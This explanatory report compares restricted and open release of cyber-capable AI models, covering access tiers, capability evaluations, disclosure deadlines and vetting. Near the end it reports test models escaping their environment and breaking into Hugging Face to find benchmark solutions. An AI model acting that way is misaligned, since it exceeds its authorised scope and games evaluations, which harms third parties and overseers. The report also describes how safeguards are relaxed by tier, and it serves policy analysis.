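# Open evaluations and defensive tools versus restricted release of frontier AI models

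## How AI models are released, tested and used for defence

Some software mistakes let an outsider read data or run commands on someone else's machine. Security researchers call such a mistake a vulnerability, or flaw, and a program that takes advantage of it an exploit. For a long time only skilled people could find flaws and write exploits, but by 2026 language models could do both. The Standard reported in *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found thousands of flaws, some decades old, in widely used software.

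A developer that discovers a new model can find software flaws has to decide who may use it. With general access, both software maintainers and criminals can search the same code for flaws. If the developer limits access to a selected group, that group gains time for repairs, but everyone else has to defend themselves without the model and trust the developer's account of it.

Anthropic and OpenAI took different approaches to restricted release within about a week of each other in April 2026. Anthropic offered Mythos to about 40 large organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers exploited them. OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme with thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and objected to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. A wider question is whether developers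 and outside researchers can build public evaluations (tests of what a model can do) and defensive tools while models go on general release, or whether defenders must get access first.

### From withheld models to open weights

A developer can keep a model entirely to itself. It then sees every use and can retrain or delete the model at any time, with no outside copies to recall. Outsiders may still benefit indirectly. For example, Anthropic (2026) uses its own models, including an early snapshot of Mythos, to look for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and reports them to the maintainers.

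A slightly more open option is to give access only to named partners, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. Nobody else can apply, and the developer knows every user, can monitor their use as far as the contract allows, and can end a partner's access.

Verified access replaces the list of names with a published check of identity and purpose, usually in tiers. The Decoder, in *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*, described how in May 2026 OpenAI's three tiers handled a request for a working exploit for a known flaw. The public model refused. The middle tier, meant for defensive work, supplied the code with documentation. GPT-5.5-Cyber, meant for authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points), ran the attack against a test server in a demonstration and took over the server. OpenAI says this variant is no more capable than the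 standard model. It refuses fewer requests but still blocks password theft and attacks on third parties.

Anthropic set up a similar system of tiers in October 2026, as Channel NewsAsia reported in *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The Defense tier covers incident response and malware analysis. The Red Team tier, which is only for organisations, adds penetration testing. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and serves a small group that tests systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet this group together, and the Glasswing partners move into this tier.

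With general access, anyone can open an account, and the developer relies on safeguards: refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and account monitoring. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, says that developers generally layer several of these safeguards. It acknowledges that many of the measures still need research to show that they work.

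A developer can release a model broadly while restricting access to some of its capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a broad release of GPT-6 Astra in which only a limited group of testers would get its full cyber capability (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). OpenAI considered Astra far more capable at cyber tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, initially to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

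In all of these arrangements, users send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model. The developer can log use, tighten a classifier overnight, close an account or switch the model off. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, reports that in June 2026 the US government invoked export-control authority to pull Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic had released it to vetted defenders. Withdrawing a model does not remove the exploits and flaw reports that users have already saved.

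Publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour, ends this control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that anyone can then copy the model indefinitely and, at little cost, remove its safeguards by training it further on new data. Such training can also weaken the safeguards by accident. The developer does not see this copying or retraining. It can forbid certain uses in the licence, but enforcement is weak. It can also publish a safer successor, though nobody has to adopt it. A developer therefore cannot restrict access to a model again after publishing its weights, which is a reason to widen access in steps.

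OpenAI tried that in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. In February it released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it said it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, while research partners studied the larger models. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers called the policy a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the full model in November. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), and OpenAI had seen "no strong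 evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. It recommended the method to developers of later, more powerful models. The episode is weak evidence for that recommendation, because one would expect to see little misuse over those nine months whether the delay worked or the model was never very dangerous.

### What an evaluation consists of

To choose among these options, a developer needs to know what its model can do, which it measures with capability evaluations. Each evaluation has a task, an environment in which the model attempts it, a harness (the software that gives the model tools and divides up the work), a grader that decides whether the attempt succeeded, and a token budget. The budget limits how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, one attempt may use.

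In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set one such task, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos in 3 of 10. Both models can sometimes do it, but a difference of one run in ten is too small to rank them. A model with a 25% success rate would complete the attack in two or fewer of ten runs about 53% of the time, and in three or more the other 47%.

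A model's score depends as much on the harness and the budget as on the task. A model with a command line and a library for writing exploits will get further than one without them, and a larger budget lets it abandon a dead end and start again. Developers set up their tests differently, and the Frontier Model Forum calls this lack of standardisation an obstacle to comparing their results.

Evaluations also differ in how closely they resemble an attack. Knowledge benchmarks consist of questions, often multiple-choice, and are easy to repeat. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into an isolated system to reach a set target, which tests practical skill but without the ambiguity a real intruder faces. A cyber range, like the British one, simulates an entire network, though usually without defenders. In red-teaming, human experts probe the model by hand. Controlled trials measure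 how much the model adds to human skill by comparing people who have it with people who have only ordinary tools such as search engines. Developers often test a model before applying safeguards, to find the upper limit of its ability, then again afterwards, and once more close to deployment. The Forum holds that no single result settles whether a model has become dangerous, and nobody has yet established which combination of results would.

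Tests of AI models differ in who may see them. Public tests have published tasks, so anyone can rerun them and check a developer's claims. Cybench and CyberGym, two public collections of security tasks, appear in Anthropic's model reports. But published tasks can end up in the training data of later models (contamination), and the best models may come to solve nearly all of them (saturation). Some tests therefore include held-out tasks that are never published, and the test's maintainers score models on these themselves. A private test stays entirely within one organisation, and outsiders see at most the results. Governments can also run classified tests that draw on secret knowledge of attack methods, and even the results may be restricted to people with a security clearance. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data and stops attackers from using them as a manual, but it also means that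 fewer people can check the work.

### One flaw, from discovery to exploitation

Defensive tools apply the same abilities to real software. In a hypothetical example, browser and phone makers build an open-source image-decoding library into their products, and the library has a flaw.

A model reads the library's code, suspects that an oversized image will overrun a block of memory, constructs such an image and crashes the program. The flaw is still only a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or hypothesis that no one has checked. Someone then triages the flaw to establish whether it is real, new and serious. Outside security firms do this for Anthropic. If the flaw passes triage, the finder reports it privately to the library's maintainers. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic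 generally has a human researcher confirm each finding before it is reported, attaches a candidate patch where its tools produce one, and tries to agree on a pace for reporting with any project that faces many reports.

The flaw usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. According to MITRE's *About CVE Records*, the record consists of the identifier, a brief description and references. Numbering authorities, mostly software vendors and experienced research organisations, assign the identifiers and can do so before the flaw becomes public.

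A CVE number shows that someone has catalogued a flaw, but not whether attackers can exploit it or whether anyone has fixed it. This limits what we can conclude from the 2026 totals. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 new CVEs by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck says the share that attackers actually exploit is steady at about 1.4%. Attackers will therefore never exploit most of these flaws, but if the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubles.

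The maintainers write and publish a fix, but this upstream patch does not yet protect any phone or browser. The companies that build the library into their products must first add the patch, test it and ship an update, which users then have to install. Tim Willis of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, has insisted that a flaw is fixed for users only when they install the patch, as TechRadar reported in *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before*.

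Attackers may find a flaw on their own before any patch exists, or they may work it out from the patch and attack machines that have not yet installed it. Google Project Zero (2019) regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even when it is not labelled as a security fix.

The ability to find flaws is dual-use because attackers and defenders do identical work up to the confirmed crash. They often share the next step as well, since a defender may write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious or to test the patch. A filter that blocks requests for exploits will therefore also block a researcher who wants to reproduce a known flaw in order to repair it. The wording of a request seldom shows whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, so verified access depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Their work differs only later, when the attacker needs one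 exploit that works on one unpatched machine and the defender needs a correct patch on all of them.

### The 90-day deadline and its end

Coordinated disclosure means telling a software's maintainers about a flaw before telling the public. People have long disagreed about how long the delay should be and who should set it. For over a decade, the researchers who went on to form Project Zero let vendors set the date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team then gave every vendor 90 days, after which it would publish the technical details even if there was no fix, and 90 days became a common reference point. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it had reported within the deadline.

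Google Project Zero defended publishing flaws that were still unfixed by arguing that this gave attackers little help. A typical report described one flaw in a chain, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have found another way in. That argument depends on exploits being hard to write, and language models have made them easier to write. The team changed its policy on 13 November 2026, and *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists its reasons. Models help attackers find and exploit flaws faster, and they make it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw while it is still secret. They also let attackers turn a patch into an exploit so quickly that the team now assumes it takes no time. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which is too many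 to negotiate over individually.

Since 2021, Project Zero had waited a further 30 days after a timely fix before disclosing a flaw, so that users could install the update. It has dropped that wait and will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic said that it would allow 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Older policies had assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that nobody else would find the same flaw. Anthropic believes that "neither assumption holds today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

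Data from Google gives some independent support to the claim about rediscovery. The company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products, and it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to its post *Expanding Transparency*. Part of that increase may only reflect a larger number of reports overall, because the figure is a count rather than a share of all reports.

The two policies differ on what to do once a patch exists. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the fix. Project Zero thinks such a wait gives users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers have already read the patch. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI left its disclosure timelines open-ended by default because it expected its models to find more complex flaws that take longer to repair.

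Vendors consulted by Project Zero warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, and that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones reported by others. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up", ITPro reported in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Under the 2028 rule, a vendor that needs 45 days to fix a flaw will release the fix 15 days after the details become public. If the fix is ready on day 29, users will have one day to install it before the details are published.

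## The case for restricting release to chosen or verified defenders

Restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start, measured from their first use of a capability to the day attackers get it too. That time comes before attackers have a model that can find a given flaw, whereas shorter disclosure deadlines cut the time between the report of a flaw and the publication of its details.

### The head-start argument

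Anthropic gave the fullest version of the argument when it announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI accepts most of it. It has four premises:

1. The capability is dual use. A model that can find and exploit flaws well enough to help defenders will also help attackers.
2. Safeguards are not yet good enough for a developer to give the model to everyone and stop only the attackers.
3. Other developers will soon have models that match it, and some may release theirs without safeguards.
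4. Defenders who get the model first can repair the most important software before that happens.

If all four premises hold, the developer should give defenders access first and widen access as safeguards improve. Each premise rules out a simpler policy. If the first were false, the developer could sell a version that is useful only for defense. If the second were false, it could release the model to everyone behind a filter. If the third were false, it could keep the model to itself and repair software at its own pace. If the fourth were false, restriction would only postpone the attacks.

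The third and fourth premises are in tension. If rivals catch up quickly, defenders need the model more urgently but get less done with it. Suppose attackers obtain an equal model nine months after the first defenders do. A fix that reaches users in month six arrives in time, but one that reaches them in month twelve leaves them exposed for three months. So defenders have to use the head start to get fixes installed, not just to find flaws.

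For the first premise, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The clearest example of dual use is in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, where the model, without human help, found several flaws and combined them into an attack that turned an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. Maintainers have patched all of these flaws.

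The two companies agree less on the second premise. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) conceded that no system can completely prevent misuse without severely hurting defensive work. But by April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) judged existing safeguards good enough for broad deployment of the company's current models and probably of the next, more powerful ones. It held that only models deliberately trained to refuse less needed tighter limits. Anthropic was more pessimistic about Mythos. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone. Those safeguards would have to stop attackers without blocking defenders' work.

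On the third premise, Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was already worried in April that large-scale AI-driven attacks would become more likely that year. On the fourth premise, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to checking, disclosing and patching them.

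### Differential access

The head-start argument is one application of a more general approach called differential access, in which a developer manages access to a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Developers have usually decided on access by asking what harm a capability could do. Advocates of differential access want them to also ask which defenders need it, and then help those defenders adopt it. Many hospitals and water companies lack the staff to use an advanced security model even when they are allowed to.

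The theory distinguishes three approaches, and developers can blend them:

- Promoting access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly, perhaps with its weights, and may add subsidies or early access for defenders who would otherwise be slow to take it up.
- Managing access suits medium-risk capabilities. The developer sets up tiers, so that an operating-system maker might get nearly unrestricted use, a vetted researcher might get help with exploits that demonstrate a flaw, and everyone else gets a model with full safeguards.
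- Denying access by default suits the highest-risk capabilities, such as a system that gives a small criminal group the abilities of a state. A few defenders still benefit. For instance, a government could keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks for power companies as a service.

To choose among these, the developer looks at the model, the defenders and its own goal. It scores the model on a seven-level scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from no skill (0) to the skill of a well-resourced state (6). The highest score in any area counts, so a model that reaches level 2 at one kind of task and level 5 at another is a level 5 model. The scale measures skill, which is only a proxy for risk. Risk also depends on how easily attackers can adopt the model, how much damage they could do and how quickly defenders could respond, all of which are much harder to estimate.

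Defenders vary in maturity (how secure they are and how readily they can adopt new tools) and in criticality (how much depends on them). Operating-system makers and large cloud companies rank high on both and get access first. So do critical organisations of low maturity, such as many energy operators, which also need help. Independent security researchers come next. Little depends on them directly, but they can find flaws in everyone's software. A precise goal narrows the choice further. For example, a developer that wants fewer flaws in existing open-source code would pick researchers who audit it, while one that wants faster responses to break-ins would pick national emergency teams.

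A drawback of this approach is that the organisations with the weakest defences get the strongest tools last, because more capable models require more mature users. Advocates answer that developers should favour defenders whose work protects others downstream, since one repair in an operating system can reach all of its users. They also warn that too much restriction would leave defenders less prepared if a hostile state steals a model or builds its own before most of them have used one.

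### Chosen partners: Project Glasswing

Glasswing comes close to denying access by default. Anthropic started with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, to test compiled programs without seeing the source code, and to attack their own systems as an intruder would.

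Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In return for access, partners were to tell each other what they learned, as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it aimed to release Mythos-class models safely in the end, after testing and refining new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

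The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many came from industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. According to Anthropic, a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. The selection therefore used the theory's two criteria, criticality and maturity, although Anthropic did not publish how it weighed them.

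Anthropic gave two reasons for Glasswing beyond the immediate repairs. It wanted institutions to get used to working with such models before cheap ones became common, and it wanted to move its own support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. But it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme's two hundred partners are at most 0.2% of that number, so it could only cover the first stage.

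### Fable for everyone, Mythos for a few

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced "swift progress" on safeguards that would let it release Mythos-level models to all customers within weeks (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). Five days later it wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed. It then split the product, putting Claude Fable 5 on general release in June with strong safeguards and keeping Claude Mythos 5 restricted.

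Fable's safeguards block dual-use cyber work regardless of who asks for it, which largely resolves the apparent contradiction. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, acknowledged that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security requests might also be routed away from Fable. Anthropic had made the safeguards stronger by making them less precise. The restricted model remained because defenders whose work the filter blocked still needed another way to get access.

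Mythos and Fable do not necessarily differ in ability. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* reports that, in the next version, the two models were identical except that Mythos had more permissive safeguards. Anthropic therefore restricts who can use the model with looser safeguards, while the general public uses the same model with stricter ones. Anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets much of what the restriction on Mythos withholds. The US government seems to have seen the two as connected, since its export-control directive in June suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

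In August Anthropic added an intermediate form of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can prompt the model directly and steer it toward harm, and much lower when the user can receive only a finished product, such as a patch or an alert. Claude Security, a tool for large business customers, therefore began to scan their code with Mythos 5 and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes. A person has to approve every patch, and the customer cannot use Mythos for anything else. Anthropic also began working with security companies to run Mythos inside their products on the same terms.

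This spreads the benefit well beyond the 200 partners, but attackers can also use a list of flaws with severity ratings, and can write the exploits with another model. The arrangement is safe only if customers scan their own code, which is easier to check for a bank's private software than for an open-source library that anyone can copy into a repository.

Anthropic kept the split in later versions. It offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted organisations because the model is highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology. The price has fallen to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about two-thirds less than for Mythos Preview. As cost becomes less of an obstacle, restricting access depends more on vetting.

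### Verified users: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

Safeguards on the leading models were refusing legitimate requests from many defenders at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded by checking who was making the request.

OpenAI had announced the idea in December 2025, when its models were improving fast. It reported that scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It began planning as if every new model might reach "High", the second-highest level in its risk framework. A model at that level can write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give real help with a stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial plant.

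OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could apply for a whole team (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). For the individual check, a company called Persona processed a photo of a government-issued identity document (Willison, 2026). Everyone who passed got existing models with fewer interruptions. In April, users willing to prove that they worked in security could ask for higher tiers and for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software for flaws or malware without the source code.

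OpenAI used the April announcement to distinguish itself from Anthropic. It wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, increasingly applied by automated systems, so that small defenders could qualify as well as large ones. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

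Because the restriction depends on the user, OpenAI needs to see what the user does. That conflicts with zero data retention, in which the developer keeps no record of a customer's requests or the model's answers, and which companies with confidential code often want. OpenAI warned that it might not offer its permissive models on those terms, especially to customers who reach them through another company's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what system the model is working on. A defender may therefore have to choose between using the better tool and keeping its code private.

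In August OpenAI reorganised the higher tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, the recommended starting point for most defenders, lets them use the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to models specially trained for writing exploits and testing security. To get either, users must pass an identity check, accept monitoring, keep to approved uses and attest that their work is lawful. From 1 September individual users also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI also set up a partner programme through which companies such as Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike can build its cyber models into their own services, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

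*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how much more a user can do in each tier. OpenAI sent each model a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login, and measured how often it responded. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's training still makes it refuse, so passing the first check makes almost no difference for these requests. However, the set consists of the most offensive kinds of work, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

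In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while the other models, including GPT-5.5-Cyber, refused. Such a tool comes close to the credential theft that OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) still ruled out for vetted defenders in May. As the model refuses less, more depends on whether OpenAI has judged the user correctly.

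GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November 2026. In a test on the Linux kernel, it reproduced 1,724 known vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical", the level above "High", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI promised to widen access beyond the first Daybreak Red customers over time.

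### How the two schemes converged

OpenAI began to restrict access more tightly within weeks of criticising central decisions. On 30 April TechCrunch ran the headline "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too" (listed in AppSec Santa, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber on 7 May in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. This variant differs mainly in refusing fewer requests, so OpenAI was restricting what users were permitted to do, as Anthropic later did with Mythos 5.1.

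Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. It already had a Cyber Verification Program, which gave approved professionals a single level of reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. The three tiers that replaced it on 6 October all include Mythos. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
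|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for the Defense tier shows an identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration details and attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. The Red Team tier requires background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of professional standing, such as a testing firm's recent credit for discovering a CVE. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, such as a redacted report. Applicants for the Specialized tier must also show which tasks they cannot carry out in the Red Team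 tier.

Anthropic also limits customers with this access to work on their own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for its clients needs a separate approval, and the clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic requires data retention by default, with exemptions for some organisations. It keeps the programme off Amazon's Bedrock platform for most customers because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety alerts, the same visibility problem that OpenAI described in April.

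By November, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a public model that blocks dual-use work, a middle level for verified defenders and a small top level for users the company selects. Independent researchers can now get Mythos through Anthropic's Defense tier, while OpenAI gives its best cyber model to selected customers. That both companies arrived at similar systems suggests that neither a short list nor an identity check was enough once they had to serve thousands of defenders and control a very capable model. It is weaker evidence that restriction works, because the companies face the same commercial and political pressures and can copy each other.

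### Who decides which defenders to protect

These schemes give two private companies a say in who can defend themselves with the best tools. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and it called the two companies kingmakers. Outsiders could not easily check who had received access. Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added that month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), although 9to5Mac (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that they included Samsung and NATO.

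The newer rules are public but leave much to judgement. Anthropic said in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government takes part in vetting for the Specialized tier, which matters to a power company in another country that wants to test its own grid. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

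Anthropic's main reply is that restricted release benefits far more people than the defenders it selects. If the Linux Foundation repairs the kernel, every server that installs the update is safer, even if its owner has never heard of Glasswing. This argument is persuasive for shared software but weaker for flaws in an organisation's own code or network configuration, which no upstream patch will fix. The finished-output products and managed services partly address these flaws. In a personal blog post, *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that gating gives large vendors a useful head start, but worries that independent maintainers will face automated discovery tools without the budgets of the companies that depend on their software.

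OpenAI replies that published criteria and automated checks replace favouritism. That holds for the lower tiers, where anyone who meets the criteria gets access. It is much less convincing for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gave first to customers it had selected. At that level, OpenAI centrally decides who gets to defend themselves, at least for a time.

Neither company can avoid this choice, because releasing a model to everyone also decides who bears the risk, and withholding it stops anyone else from using it for defence. A more useful complaint is that the companies answer to no one for their selections. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from the private and public sectors might be ideal for this work in the medium term. Six months later, its new rules still left the decision with Anthropic and, for the top tier, with the US government.

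### When vetting fails

The head-start argument also depends on restriction keeping attackers out. An attacker might pass the check with a false identity, work for a vetted company or steal an employee's account. Wider access makes this more likely. Suppose each organisation or user with access has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach in a year is then about 5% with 50 of them, 18% with 200 and 95% with 3,000. The 0.1% is only an assumption, but at rates close to it, a scheme the size of OpenAI's would probably let in some attackers, while one the size of Glasswing might let in none.

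Even Glasswing may not have kept outsiders out, as some reportedly gained access to Mythos without Anthropic's authorisation. Anthropic did not mention the incident in its June post on the expansion or its August post on wider access, so neither post helps to establish how the outsiders got in, what they did with the model or whether the vetting changed as a result. If the report is right, it suggests that limiting access to a short list of partners is not enough to keep everyone else out. How much it counts against identity checks depends on how the outsiders got in, because an intruder who uses someone else's access never goes through the check.

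Both companies reply that vetting is only one safeguard. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could not rely on vetted access alone and would combine it with monitoring, training and controls on its systems. The developer can close a compromised account and can often see from its records what the intruder asked for. Hardware keys, short-lived access keys and limits on the number of users make accounts harder to steal and misuse easier to trace. These measures make a breach less damaging than the theft of the model's weights. But Anthropic asks organisations to attest to many of the security controls, which is weaker than inspecting them, and monitoring is of little use for customers exempt from data retention.

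Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model with reduced cyber refusals. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the solutions to a benchmark, Business Standard reported. An identity check would not have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI itself. The next month, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and advised customers to isolate them from sensitive systems and the open internet.

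OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits of an authorised test. Without special instructions, the model avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope in 99.93% of OpenAI's own tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI recorded no failures when the model was given instructions written for deployment. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) notes that the training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so the model may do less well in situations less like that one. OpenAI has also added more frequent check-ins during high-risk work and further monitoring for models that break the rules, so it now monitors the model as well as the vetted defender using it.

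## The case for open evaluations and tools without holding models back

Critics of restricted release often call for more openness, but they ask for different things. Some want developers and governments to publish their evaluations, so that outsiders can check what a model can do. Some want public defensive tools, so that anyone can scan and repair software with whatever model they have. Others want developers to publish model weights. People often treat these demands as the same, although only publishing the weights is incompatible with restricted release. A developer can publish its tests and scanning tools and still give its best model to only two hundred partners.

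The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, combines openness with restriction. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a CSIS paper funded by Google.org, recommends that technology companies make some of their security tools open-source and that the government review new models as transparently as possible. It also supports a 30-day government review before a model's release and says defenders need trusted-access programmes.

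Developers of open-weight models go further. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* argues that defenders solve the hardest problems by learning from each other openly and quickly. NVIDIA publishes software for testing and confining agents, and the weights, datasets and training techniques of its Nemotron models. It also sells chips for running such models.

### Public tests of restricted models

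Public evaluations let outsiders check a developer's claims about a model they can't use. ExploitGym, a test that academics built with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has 898 challenges based on real flaws. In each one, an agent gets a vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and a place to experiment, and must write a working exploit.

In *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, fdaudens reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, but it still has a score on a test that other people can run on other models. The score is also more precise than a statement that the model is too dangerous to release. Mythos Preview failed more than four-fifths of the challenges, even though the researchers had removed its safeguards and switched off several standard protections in the target software.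 Most of the successful attacks stopped working when the researchers switched those protections back on, which shows that ordinary hardening still helps defenders.

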